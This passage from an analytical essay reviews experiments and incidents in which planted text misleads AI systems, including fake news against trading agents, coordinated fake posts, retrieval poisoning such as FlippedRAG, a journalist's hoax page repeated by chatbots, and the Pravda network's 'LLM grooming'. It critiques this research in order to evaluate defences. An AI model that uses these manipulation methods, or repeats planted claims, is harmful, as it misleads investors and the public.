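| Rizvani and colleagues | Alters one stock's headlines for one day | Return after 14 months | Average loss of 3.2 to 3.7 points |
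| Liu and colleagues | Adds altered news every day and biases the agent's instructions | Decisions that differ from the original | 26.67% |
| Yan and colleagues | Replaces news about some companies for a month | Return after one month | 5.3%, against 11.6% with genuine news |

Wang and Saxena contrast two stories of their own, which changed the agent's decision on every stock, with the 26.67% of decisions changed in Liu and colleagues' study. The comparison means little because the experiments were set up so differently. Wang and Saxena showed each story directly to an agent with no memory, on one day. Liu and colleagues followed a single asset for 60 days with an agent that had to find the altered articles by searching, and these made up 69% of what it retrieved.

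The choice of cases matters at least as much. In Wang and Saxena's study, the rate is 0% when the agent already owns the stock and 100% for the arrest story in the main test. They could have obtained almost any average by changing the mix of these cases. Financial losses are no easier to compare, because they depend on how prices moved after each changed trade. A fair ranking would need the same agent, stocks, dates and amount of planted text for every attack, as well as a placebo run.

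## Experiments with social posts and apparent agreement

An AI analyst often reads social posts to find out what people think, for example whether small investors have turned against a company. Fake accounts can mislead it even if none of their posts contains a false fact, because the analyst counts those posts as the opinions of real people.

In an invented example, 1,000 people post about a company and 40% of the posts are favourable. Someone then adds 200 favourable posts from fake accounts. The favourable share becomes

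$$\frac{400+200}{1{,}000+200}=50\%,$$

so an analyst that would have described opinion as mostly unfavourable now describes it as evenly divided. Another 300 fakes would raise the figure to 60%. No real person has changed their mind, and checking the posts one by one would reveal nothing, since a search can't refute "I like this company".

Repeated posts count for more when an analyst is measuring opinion than when it is checking a fact. If ten people repeat one article saying that police arrested a chief executive, they add almost no evidence that the arrest happened, as the mathematics of copied reports implies. But if the question is what people think, all ten count, wherever they got their opinion. An analyst that measures opinion therefore needs to verify that each account belongs to a different real person. Filtering out near-identical posts would remove genuine investors who repeat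 a slogan and miss fakes that use varied wording.

Many systems don't give the model every post. If software ranks the posts and passes only the top twenty to the model, the share of fakes among those twenty could be far above or below the 17% in the example.

### Planted posts in a trading system

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured how far planted posts spread through a multi-agent trading system. One agent reads social posts, another reads news and a third reads company fundamentals. A coordinator combines their reports into a view of the stock, and other components check risk and place orders. The system used GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares in a simulation covering November 2021.

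The attacker could add a limited number of ordinary-looking posts each day. Sua and colleagues don't report the limit, but they adjusted it so that planted posts made up 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% or 75% of what the social analyst read. One attacker wrote only strongly negative posts. Another wrote favourable and unfavourable posts at random, which works as a rough placebo.

With 15% negative posts, the social analyst's numerical forecast for Apple fell by 0.78 on average, and with 75% it fell by 1.41. The smallest share of negative posts, which is about the proportion of fakes in the example above, produced more than half of the largest effect. The random posts *raised* the forecast by 0.08 to 0.28, so the presence of extra posts doesn't by itself explain the fall. But when Sua and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, random posts also lowered the forecast, by a fifth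 to a third as much as negative ones did.

They compared five ways of connecting the agents. These are the GPT-4o-mini results with 75% negative posts, as differences from a run with none:

| Design | Social analyst's forecast | Final forecast | Return, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | −1.39 | −1.39 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −1.41 | −0.59 | −4.4 |
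| Three analysts, two coordinators that confer | −1.29 | −0.48 | −1.4 |
| One coordinator looks for good signs, another for bad | −1.06 | −0.59 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping tasks | −1.28 | −0.40 | −0.8 |

Dividing the work helped, probably because the news and fundamentals analysts never saw the planted posts and so diluted them. But the table only partly supports the conclusion that better coordinators stop the spread. The design with separate coordinators for good and bad signs ended with the same shift in its final forecast as the ordinary design, and the two were close at most other doses too. It lost less money because it traded differently on a forecast that had moved just as far. (With Qwen2.5-7B, its final forecast did move less, by 0.37 against 0.87.)

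The losses also depend on the month. Apple's share price rose in November 2021, so an agent that became pessimistic missed some of the gain, and Sua and colleagues acknowledge that a long decline could give different results. In their abstract, they emphasize the Sharpe ratio, which compares return with volatility, but one month is too short to measure it well. When they attacked TradingAgents, an existing multi-agent design, its Sharpe ratio improved at every dose while its return fell by about two points.

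The experiment begins after the posts have passed any filter and reached the top of the ranking. It measures how a system responds to a feed that is 15% fake, but not how many accounts an attacker would need to produce one.

### More posts, more voices or a claimed majority

A burst of fake posts can influence a model in three ways. It adds text on one side, it seems to come from many separate people, and some posts may claim that everybody agrees. Sua and colleagues did not vary these three factors separately. Wang and Saxena's trading study included both invented agreement and a claimed shift in opinion, but those texts also differed in other ways.

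Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, come closest to separating the effects, though they used news reports instead of social posts. They gave four models reports about invented people from invented outlets and asked whether each claim was true. Because the people did not exist, the models had no stored knowledge to check against, and without a report they accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

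| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
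| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Repetition alone clearly affected only phi4, which accepted three times as many claims after three copies from one outlet as after one report. Llama 3.2 was affected only when the copies carried different outlets' names. Different names alone had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted every claim when the wording varied too. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so more reports could have little further effect.

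Repeating a false claim more times did not always make models more likely to accept it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten identical copies than after three (44% and 50%). When the three copies carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55%, perhaps because three rival news organizations would not normally publish the same text.

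Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for different wording is understandable, since different wording is some evidence that people wrote separately. But it is a poor test when software can easily reword a report. The model's response to the one-source note is harder to defend. Three copies of one report should justify about as much belief as the report itself, which the model accepted 64% of the time, but it accepted nothing when the note was included. It also rejected every *true* claim about the invented people. The note seems to have worked as a warning, so attaching such notes to syndicated news might make this model reject a lot of accurate reporting.

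An instruction to discount shared sources can reduce accuracy in newer models too. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once. Both models followed the instruction in all 744 cases where reports from the same source had independent errors, and their estimates became less accurate.

Three copies of a report had much less effect when they contradicted the models' stored knowledge. In the three larger models, they raised acceptance of such falsehoods from 6% or 7% without a report to between 16% and 31%. This week's opinion about a company is more like the claims about invented people, since a model has no stored record of it.

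The note falsely claiming independence came closest to an explicit claim of agreement in that experiment, and it did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. Tests based on the psychologist Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s provide stronger evidence that models follow a group. Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after actors in the room had given the same wrong answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) adapted the idea into a benchmark for language models.

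Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model chose a word 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked its less preferred alternative. If the model sometimes produced that alternative unprompted, one other participant raised the word's share of the choices by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49, with most of the increase coming from the first five. If the word was new to the model but close in meaning to its preferred word, ten participants raised the share by 30 points. If the two words were far apart in meaning, the group had no effect.

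So agreement moved these models among answers they already treated as plausible. Investors could plausibly be described as either "cautious" or "worried", so agreement might sway a model's summary of opinion more easily than its report of a fact. But several words fitted each sentence, so a model that swapped one for another made no error. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could move a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps.

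The group was also unanimous, whereas posts in a real feed rarely all agree, and Asch found that dissent weakened conformity in people. The prompt also listed each participant's answer, which presented more opinions and made them appear independent. A single post claiming that "most investors are selling" does neither, and there is little evidence on the effect of such claims alone.

### Opinions in answers based on search

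Outside finance, researchers have tried to change the opinions expressed by systems that search a document collection before answering. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, used 30 disputed questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, and a collection of about 500,000 documents. For each question, they took three to ten documents that already supported the side they wanted and added a short phrase to each so that the search would rank it higher. The model read the top three results.

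With Llama 3 and one common search model, this changed the stance of 53% of answers in either direction. Asking the same questions twice without any tampering changed 7%. Across four search models and three language models, the rate ranged from 30% to 57%. (Another table in the paper gives 63% for what looks like one of the 53% settings. With 30 questions, that is a difference of three answers.)

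Much of the effect came from the search results. With the most resistant search model, the attack raised the desired side's share of the top three results by 11 to 16 percentage points, and 30% to 40% of Llama 3's answers changed. In the 53% setting, that share rose by 37 points. A model that faithfully summarises three passages on one side will give a one-sided answer, much as an analyst that correctly counts fake posts will report the wrong opinion.

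Chen and colleagues also checked whether the answers affected people's views. On a seven-point scale, support for medical aid in dying averaged 2.7 among people exposed to the manipulated system and 4.7 in a control group. On genetically modified organisms and corporate tax, the groups differed by less than one point.

Later attacks target whole topics or use text designed to be more effective. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) reports an average shift of 0.26 on its stance measure for a small Qwen model, compared with 0.09 for the older PoisonedRAG attack. But Chen and colleagues found PoisonedRAG about as effective as their own method. The results probably differ because PoisonedRAG builds its documents around one exact question, so it works well when a test asks that question and badly when users phrase it in other ways.

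*Confundo* (2026) claims a stronger effect than FlippedRAG or Topic-FlipRAG, using a system that gave negative answers to only 6% of questions before the attack. However, it scores the answers with a sentiment classifier, and tone does not reliably indicate opinion, since an answer can support a ban in very negative language. *DiscourseFlip* (2026) instructs its simulated target system to treat the retrieved text as absolute truth, so success there is weak evidence that the attack would work on a system with more cautious instructions.

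Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, study an attacker closer to someone with a few social accounts, who can publish new text but can't edit other people's. (This is Prateek Saxena, not the Nitesh Saxena of the trading study.) The planted passages are accurate but one-sided. Wu and Saxena generate passages with a range of views, score how strongly each takes a side, and plant the most extreme. The scores closely matched GPT-5.2's ratings of 350 passages (rank correlation 0.91). Across 452 topics, answers tended to be more one-sided when the retrieved passages were more one-sided.

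### Reviews and comments

Online shops increasingly show a model-written summary of customer reviews, and the arithmetic of the opening example applies directly to these summaries. Obscure products with few reviews take fewer fakes to distort. If 8 of 20 reviews are favourable, adding four favourable fakes raises the share to 50%. A summary may also be easier to distort than an average rating because it has room for only a few themes. A handful of fakes that all complain about overheating might put overheating into the summary while barely changing the average rating.

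That last possibility is a guess. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor models could tell machine-written product reviews from real ones, so a summariser probably can't filter out the fakes by their wording. But the study only tested detection. No one seems to have published an experiment that plants fake reviews or comments and measures how an AI summary changes, although it would be easy to run on a copy of a shop's page.

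### A test with coordinated accounts

None of these studies tests a working social-monitoring system against coordinated accounts. Legal risk is one obstacle. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) has a trading agent write potentially misleading posts, but uses a simulated offline feed to avoid accidental securities fraud.

A closed copy of a platform would avoid that problem if the operator ran its real software on it, including the steps that collect posts, rank them and remove spam. The accounts would need believable histories, posting times and links to one another, which a real monitoring system can use but a bare list of posts lacks. The researchers would also need a true answer to compare with the system's estimate, which they could get by recruiting real users and asking them privately what they think of a company.

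Researchers could separate the three effects by adding 200 favourable posts from one account, then the same posts from 200 accounts, and then a single post claiming that most investors are favourable. As a placebo, they could add 200 posts with the same 40% favourable share as the genuine posts, which should leave the estimate unchanged. They would need to record how many planted posts remained after each step, as well as how the final summary or trade changed.

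The most demanding comparison would use 200 real people who become enthusiastic on the same afternoon, perhaps after a good product launch. They would post at similar times and repeat one another's phrases, much as coordinated fake accounts do. A system that ignored them would look very secure against fake accounts but would miss the change in opinion it is meant to detect.

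## Tests of deployed chatbots and search assistants

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers put the false text into a closed archive or straight into the model's context. In a test of a public product, a false page has to get past the product's own search and instructions to affect the answer, but the tester can't see which pages the product searches or what its instructions are. Some testers publish a harmless lie and wait to see whether a chatbot repeats it. Others ask about lies that are already circulating.

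### A hot-dog eating champion

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. The others on the list were invented people and real reporters who had given permission. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were all repeating the claim within a day, and only Anthropic's Claude was not.

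Because Germain made the contest up, any answer that mentioned it must have come from his page, directly or through a copy. The page was only a day old, and developers take far longer than that to train and release a model, so the products can only have found it by searching.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's records show almost no earlier searches for the subject, which makes it easy for one page to dominate. This is an example of a data void. AI Overviews had trouble with such subjects even when nobody was trying to fool it. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Germain recalls the feature advising people to eat at least one small rock a day, presumably because there was little serious writing on the question.

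Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview, after his BBC story came out, the interviewer searched for them on Google. The AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who does not exist.

Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot (Germain couldn't remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT) still named him as champion. He thinks this was mainly because more pages carried his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false. If he is right, the debunking helped the hoax, though an outsider can't tell whether it only pushed his original page up the rankings or the chatbot treated the BBC article as support for the claim.

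Claude's answer is also ambiguous, because Claude may have read the page and doubted it, or its search may have missed it. Zhang and Stadie could distinguish these cases in their forecasting experiments because they controlled the archive.

A reader might reasonably take Germain's page at face value, since few people have a reason to lie about hot dogs, but the fact that he ranked himself first on his own website should have counted against him. Germain makes this point himself. Someone who finds the page through an ordinary search can see whose it is and allow for bias, while an AI summary presents the claim as an answer, and most people don't follow the link.

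The same weakness matters more when money is involved. Germain cites a study in which roughly 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product in a category cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. He also found answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the product's maker had put online.

This demonstration proves that one page can be enough, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens, since Germain chose a subject on which he expected to succeed.

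### Google's policy

On 15 May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. Google may rank an offending site lower or leave it out of the results. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* presents the change as a response to the BBC story. Google's own record of such changes, *Latest documentation updates*, doesn't mention the BBC and calls the new wording a clarification that the spam policies apply to all of Google Search.

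If it was only a clarification, the rules already covered Germain's page in February and did not stop it. That isn't very surprising. Most of the practices on Google's list leave traces that software can look for, such as hidden text, paid links or thousands of near-identical pages, but Germain wrote one ordinary page by hand. It broke the rules because he meant to fool the software, and the text of a page doesn't reveal that intent.

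The policy is probably better suited to bulk operations. It forbids generating many pages by copying or translating other sites' material to manipulate rankings, and spreading those pages over several sites to hide the scale.

For a false report of an arrest, how quickly Google acts matters more than how the rule is worded. Google can demote a site once it has detected a violation, but a trading agent may read the report within minutes. The rule also covers only Google Search, so an operator whose system uses another search engine has only the protection that engine provides.

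Later in May, Google extended its preferred sources feature to its AI answers. The feature lets readers choose outlets they want to see more often. This could help with subjects those outlets cover, but presumably none of them had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists.

### Questions with a falsehood built in

In August 2026, the US public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on existing Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery. Russia had shelled it in June, but accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Across all 30 questions,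 the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claim. The AI summaries above the search results also did worse than the chatbots.

This result seems to conflict with the BBC test, probably because chatbots had much more accurate information about the war in Ukraine than about the South Dakota championship. News organisations around the world report on the war, so a chatbot that searched for the monastery would presumably find accurate accounts of the attack. Its training data also covered Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For the championship, chatbots had neither news reports nor training data that contradicted the false claim.

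A search engine that returns pages matching the words "Ukraine bombed the monastery" has arguably done its job, because a list of links doesn't assert anything. An AI summary does, so its failures are more serious. I can only guess why summaries do worse than chatbots, but a search company has to produce them almost instantly for an enormous number of queries, which probably leaves less time to look further.

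NewsGuard's own audits have found much higher failure rates. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing false information about the news rose from 18% to 35% across ten products. Inflection's chatbot gave false information 57% of the time and Perplexity 47%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for eleven products in January 2026.

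NewsGuard bases each audit on whatever false claims are spreading at the time, so the apparent rise and partial recovery in these numbers may reflect different questions rather than changes in the products. A product can also score worse because it now answers such questions instead of declining them, even if it is no easier to mislead.

The wording of the questions affects the rates even more. NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a "malicious" request that tries to get round the product's safeguards. Consider a chatbot that knows every claim is false but writes whatever a user asks for. If it failed every malicious request and passed everything else, it would score

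$$\frac{0+0+1}{3}\approx 33\%,$$

which is about as bad as the averages that NewsGuard reports. Nothing would have deceived it. As with Ghostwriter, an obedient model looks the same as a misled one. Someone who runs an automated analyst would want the rate for neutral questions by itself.

### Before and after a correction

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) tested the effect of a published correction, which the forecasting and trading experiments did not. It asked chatbots about fake content and false claims, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels, before and after publishing its own checks of those claims. Several models gave misinformation both times.

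So publishing a correction does not reliably stop chatbots from repeating a falsehood. This could happen for at least two reasons. The product's search might not return the fact-check, in which case the remedy would be better search. Or it might return the fact-check along with more pages that repeat the falsehood, and the model might accept the more common claim, in which case the remedy would be a better way of weighing sources.

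A before-and-after comparison also mixes the effect of the fact-check with that of anything else that changed in between, such as coverage by other outlets or an update to the product. To isolate the fact-check's effect, Full Fact could publish checks of a random half of a list of false claims, ask the chatbots about all the claims, and then publish the remaining checks.

Corrections seem to reach chatbots in some cases. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that models begin to cite debunks and reliable reports as these appear, and that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will probably get different answers. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's old questions: whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, and whether fighters of the Azov battalion had burned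 an effigy of Donald Trump. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

NewsGuard attributes this variation to changes in the chatbots rather than a flaw in its audits. That is fair, but such changes make the audits hard to verify. Publishing an audit also helps fill the information void it measured, because it adds at least one page explaining that the claim is false. A later tester who finds no problem may be seeing the effect of the published audit.

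### The Pravda network

The two Ukrainian stories came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that publishes millions of articles. The network has no connection with the successor to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing original.

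The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the network was written more for machines than for people, a practice it called "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group describes getting chatbots to reproduce propaganda as the network's "potential intent". The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is at least consistent with the theory that people were not the main audience.

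But a small readership is weak evidence of that intent, because the operators may have other aims. They may want to push stories up ordinary search results, show their funders a large number of articles, or have other people cite the stories. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the Community Notes that X users attach to posts.

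In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that 33% of the chatbots' answers repeated the falsehoods. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not release its full set of questions or its scoring rules. They also accuse it of using obscure questions meant to evade safety filters, and of counting answers as repeating a falsehood even when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

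The researchers ran their own test on 22 April 2025. From Manchester and from Bern, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, with four separate sessions per chatbot in each city. Each question also asked for an explanation and a list of sources. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers did both.

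The citations depended heavily on how obscure the question was:

| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian missile? | 160 | 20 |

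Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain these citations better than grooming does. They argue that if the Pravda network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, the chatbots cited Pravda when reputable outlets had written nothing on the subject.

The table supports the researchers' claim about where the citations come from, but partly because of how they designed the test. They wrote the most obscure questions to match particular Pravda stories, so Pravda pages were bound to be among the best matches. The test also included only three well-known claims. Most of the citations came from one product, Copilot, which gave 28 of the 34. Grok-2 gave six, and the other two products gave none.

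The false answers are harder to explain with data voids. Of the 21 answers that supported false claims, 17 had no Pravda link. Gemini gave two thirds of them (14, or 13.5% of its 104 answers), but it never cited Pravda and showed no sign of having found the network's pages.

Those answers might rest on other sites carrying the same stories, since Pravda copies most of its material. They might also be guesses. Gemini's verdicts differed between sessions about 17% of the time, compared with 3% or 4% for the other products, and a model that had firmly learned a false claim would probably be more consistent. Or the answers might come from training data, the route that worries people who write about grooming. A chatbot that learned a claim in training can repeat it without citing the page it came from. Counting citations therefore tests whether Pravda reaches chatbots through search, but is nearly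 useless for testing whether it reaches them through training.

The 5% figure may also slightly understate how often the chatbots were misled. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the claim did so while describing "conflicting reports". The researchers reasonably did not count these answers as support. But an attacker who wants to move a forecast may only need a model to call an event disputed when it would otherwise have called it impossible.

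### What would separate the explanations

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because part of the dispute is over what counts as grooming. NewsGuard's definition, as Alyukov and colleagues describe it, includes publishing falsehoods in the hope that a chatbot's search engine will find them. By that definition, grooming had a small success when Copilot cited a Pravda page because nobody else had covered the subject. Alyukov and colleagues test a narrower theory about training data, and attribute the same answer to a data void.

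Other researchers treat data voids as something propagandists exploit. Sadeghi (2025), of NewsGuard, describes in *AI and Data Voids* how propaganda fills gaps in online information. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots.

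Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network doesn't seem to target anything. It translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while a network that wanted to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This is a good argument about intent, but a network that publishes millions of articles on everything will still fill a great many voids.

It is much easier to test how the false claim gets into the answer than why somebody published it. A researcher could ask each question with the product's search switched off. If the false answer disappears, it came from search. If it remains, the researcher could ask an older model, trained before the network published the claim. If only the newer model gives the false answer, that would suggest it learned the claim in training, although the researcher would have to test many claims to rule out chance.

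To test the data-void explanation, researchers could collect 40 obscure falsehoods from the Pravda network and arrange for a reputable outlet to publish accurate reports on 20 of them, chosen at random. If the chatbots then stopped citing Pravda on those 20 but kept citing it on the other 20, the lack of good coverage must have been necessary for them to cite it. The experiment would also test a remedy proposed by Alyukov and colleagues, who recommend that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids.

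Some of the best evidence on coverage comes from a July 2026 NewsGuard test, which put ten pro-China falsehoods to eleven products in Mandarin and English. The products repeated the falsehoods in 33% of Mandarin answers and 24% of English answers. The claims and products were the same in both languages, so neither can explain the gap. NewsGuard attributes it to the sources available in each language, an explanation similar to the data-void theory. But models also learn from different text in different languages, so this result, too, could come from either training or search. Because the test used only ten claims, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

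Google's spam policy might explain why Gemini never cited Pravda. The network's copied and translated articles look like the bulk content that the policy forbids, so Google may have ranked the sites lower in its results before Gemini searched. Microsoft's Copilot relies on a different search engine. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this explanation, but if it is true, spam filtering accounts for some of what looks like good judgement by a chatbot.

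### From chatbots to analysts

The correct answer to all 13 of Alyukov and colleagues' questions was no, so a chatbot that said no to everything would have scored perfectly. NPR and NewsGuard's 30 questions have a similar weakness, because each was based on a falsehood and a product earned credit by objecting. Without questions based on true claims, such as why *Russia* shelled the monastery, these tests can't measure the false-positive rate.

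The form of the question probably also makes products look more sceptical than they are in ordinary use. "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" prompts the model to check one doubtful claim, whereas an automated analyst reads the claim as one item among many while doing another task. Zhang and Stadie's models were good at spotting false articles when asked to, but hardly ever questioned them while forecasting. This may be a large part of why laboratory attacks on forecasters succeed most of the time while Alyukov and colleagues found a failure rate of 5%. The products, the falsehoods and the amount of genuine coverage also differ, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of the question's form.

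Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary people are unlikely to encounter this kind of disinformation, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the product's safeguards would also have to fail. That seems right for ordinary people, but asking such questions is much of an analyst's job. An investor might well use the software to ask whether a small mining company has lost its licence in a province that no international newspaper covers, and a single planted page could be most of what the search returns.

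Germain says he trusts AI answers on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree, but distrusts them on anything brand new, including the news.

In an audit closer to an analyst's work, the tester would ask for a summary of the week's news about a company, or for the chance that the company will miss a debt payment, without mentioning the false claim. The tester would then record whether the claim appeared in the answer or changed the estimate. The test would also need some companies with true but surprising news.

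## Market records: false news and companies that write for machines

A chatbot test can show that software repeats a lie, but not that anyone loses money by believing it. Market records are better evidence of losses because they give times and prices for both the false story and the recovery. However, they show only that traders sold, not whether a person or a program made the decision.

### Sixteen minutes in August 2000

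In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, sold short 3,000 shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, at about $80 each. The price then rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000. Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, which distributed press releases. On the evening of 24 August he pretended to act for Emulex and emailed Internet Wire a false release. In it he claimed that Emulex was under investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that its chief executive had resigned, and that a reported profit would become a loss.

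According to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000), Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 the next morning, and a news service ran a headline based on it at 10:13. Over the next 16 minutes the share price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, cutting the company's value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false. The shares closed that day at $105.75, above their price just before the headline. That was 6% below the previous day's close of $113.06, a figure given by the Page Society (2002), an association of corporate communications executives.

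In the 43 minutes between the release's publication and the headline, the shares stayed close to their usual range. They were 8% below the previous close when the headline appeared, and some of that drop may have been ordinary trading. They collapsed after a news service repeated the claim. Several news organisations republished the release, so a reader who counted outlets would have found plenty of agreement, but all of them relied on one email, which a phone call to Emulex would have shown to be false.

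People who had sold near the bottom did not benefit from the quick recovery. Jakob closed his short position before the halt at a profit of more than $54,000, bought 3,500 shares minutes later, and sold them the following Monday for a further gain of $186,000. Unlike the attacker in the trading experiments, he had special knowledge of where the price would go next, because his story was large enough to move the price by itself and he knew it would turn out to be false.

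### The Associated Press tweet

At 1:07:50 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 145 points, or 1%, and returned to its earlier level about four minutes later, according to The TRADE's *Don't make a hash of it!* KQED reported that Reuters estimated the fall briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the companies in the S&P 500 index. WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* puts the figure at $121 billion. Checking which account had posted the tweet would not have exposed it as false, because the account did belong to the Associated Press.

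People often cite this episode as a case of false news misleading computers. Some trading firms did have software that could read the tweet. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes services that gave each word in a news story a positive or negative score and added up the scores. One supplier had let its clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009, but it was unclear whether the two main news services included Twitter.

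The timing suggests that people traded first. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds. Most also respond only to particular kinds of news, such as the monthly jobs figures. Hunsader thinks people began the selling, and programs designed to follow the market then joined in and made the fall steeper.

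Fifteen seconds is a good argument against software that trades the instant it sees a word like "explosions", but a weaker one against software that waits for other people to repeat a story. Users retweeted this story 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to R&D World.

In *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, Baldauf and Mollner (2016) used trading records from the Toronto Stock Exchange to study liquidity providers, the traders who post standing offers to buy and sell. Those who traded through faster firms cancelled their outdated offers sooner, which left slower traders to buy at prices that were already too high, and were then quicker to post offers at the new prices. Baldauf and Mollner estimate that this earned a faster firm about 79 cents a second more than a slower one, roughly what an average liquidity provider made from such trades. So even a price fall that reverses in minutes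 moves money from slow traders to fast ones.

These records show that fast traders responded quickly, but not what they were responding to. A program that never read the tweet could have reacted to falling prices in a related security. The records identify the firm that handled each trade, but that firm may have had several clients. Baldauf and Mollner did not try to find out who started the selling. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* argues more generally that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult. The share of the fall that began with software reading the tweet could be anything from none to most, and only the trading firms' own logs could narrow that range.

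If software did read the tweet, it probably read it very differently from how a language model would. A program that adds up word scores might count even a denial as bad news, because the denial also mentions explosions. A language model should understand the denial, but for the first few minutes it would still have had to assess the tweet without one.

### Paid articles on investor sites

Both hoaxes collapsed as soon as someone with authority denied them. False articles about small companies can last much longer, partly because the company may be paying for them.

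Seeking Alpha is a website where independent contributors write about shares. A public relations firm offered one of them, Rick Pearson, money to promote certain companies without disclosing the payment. He pretended to accept, collected evidence on other authors, and gave it to the SEC. In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) combined the articles he had identified with others from the SEC, for a total of 171 articles by 20 authors about 47 listed companies. One article praised a drug-delivery technology that the company, Biozone, had stopped developing the year before. For comparison, they used 334 articles by the same authors that did not appear to be paid promotions.

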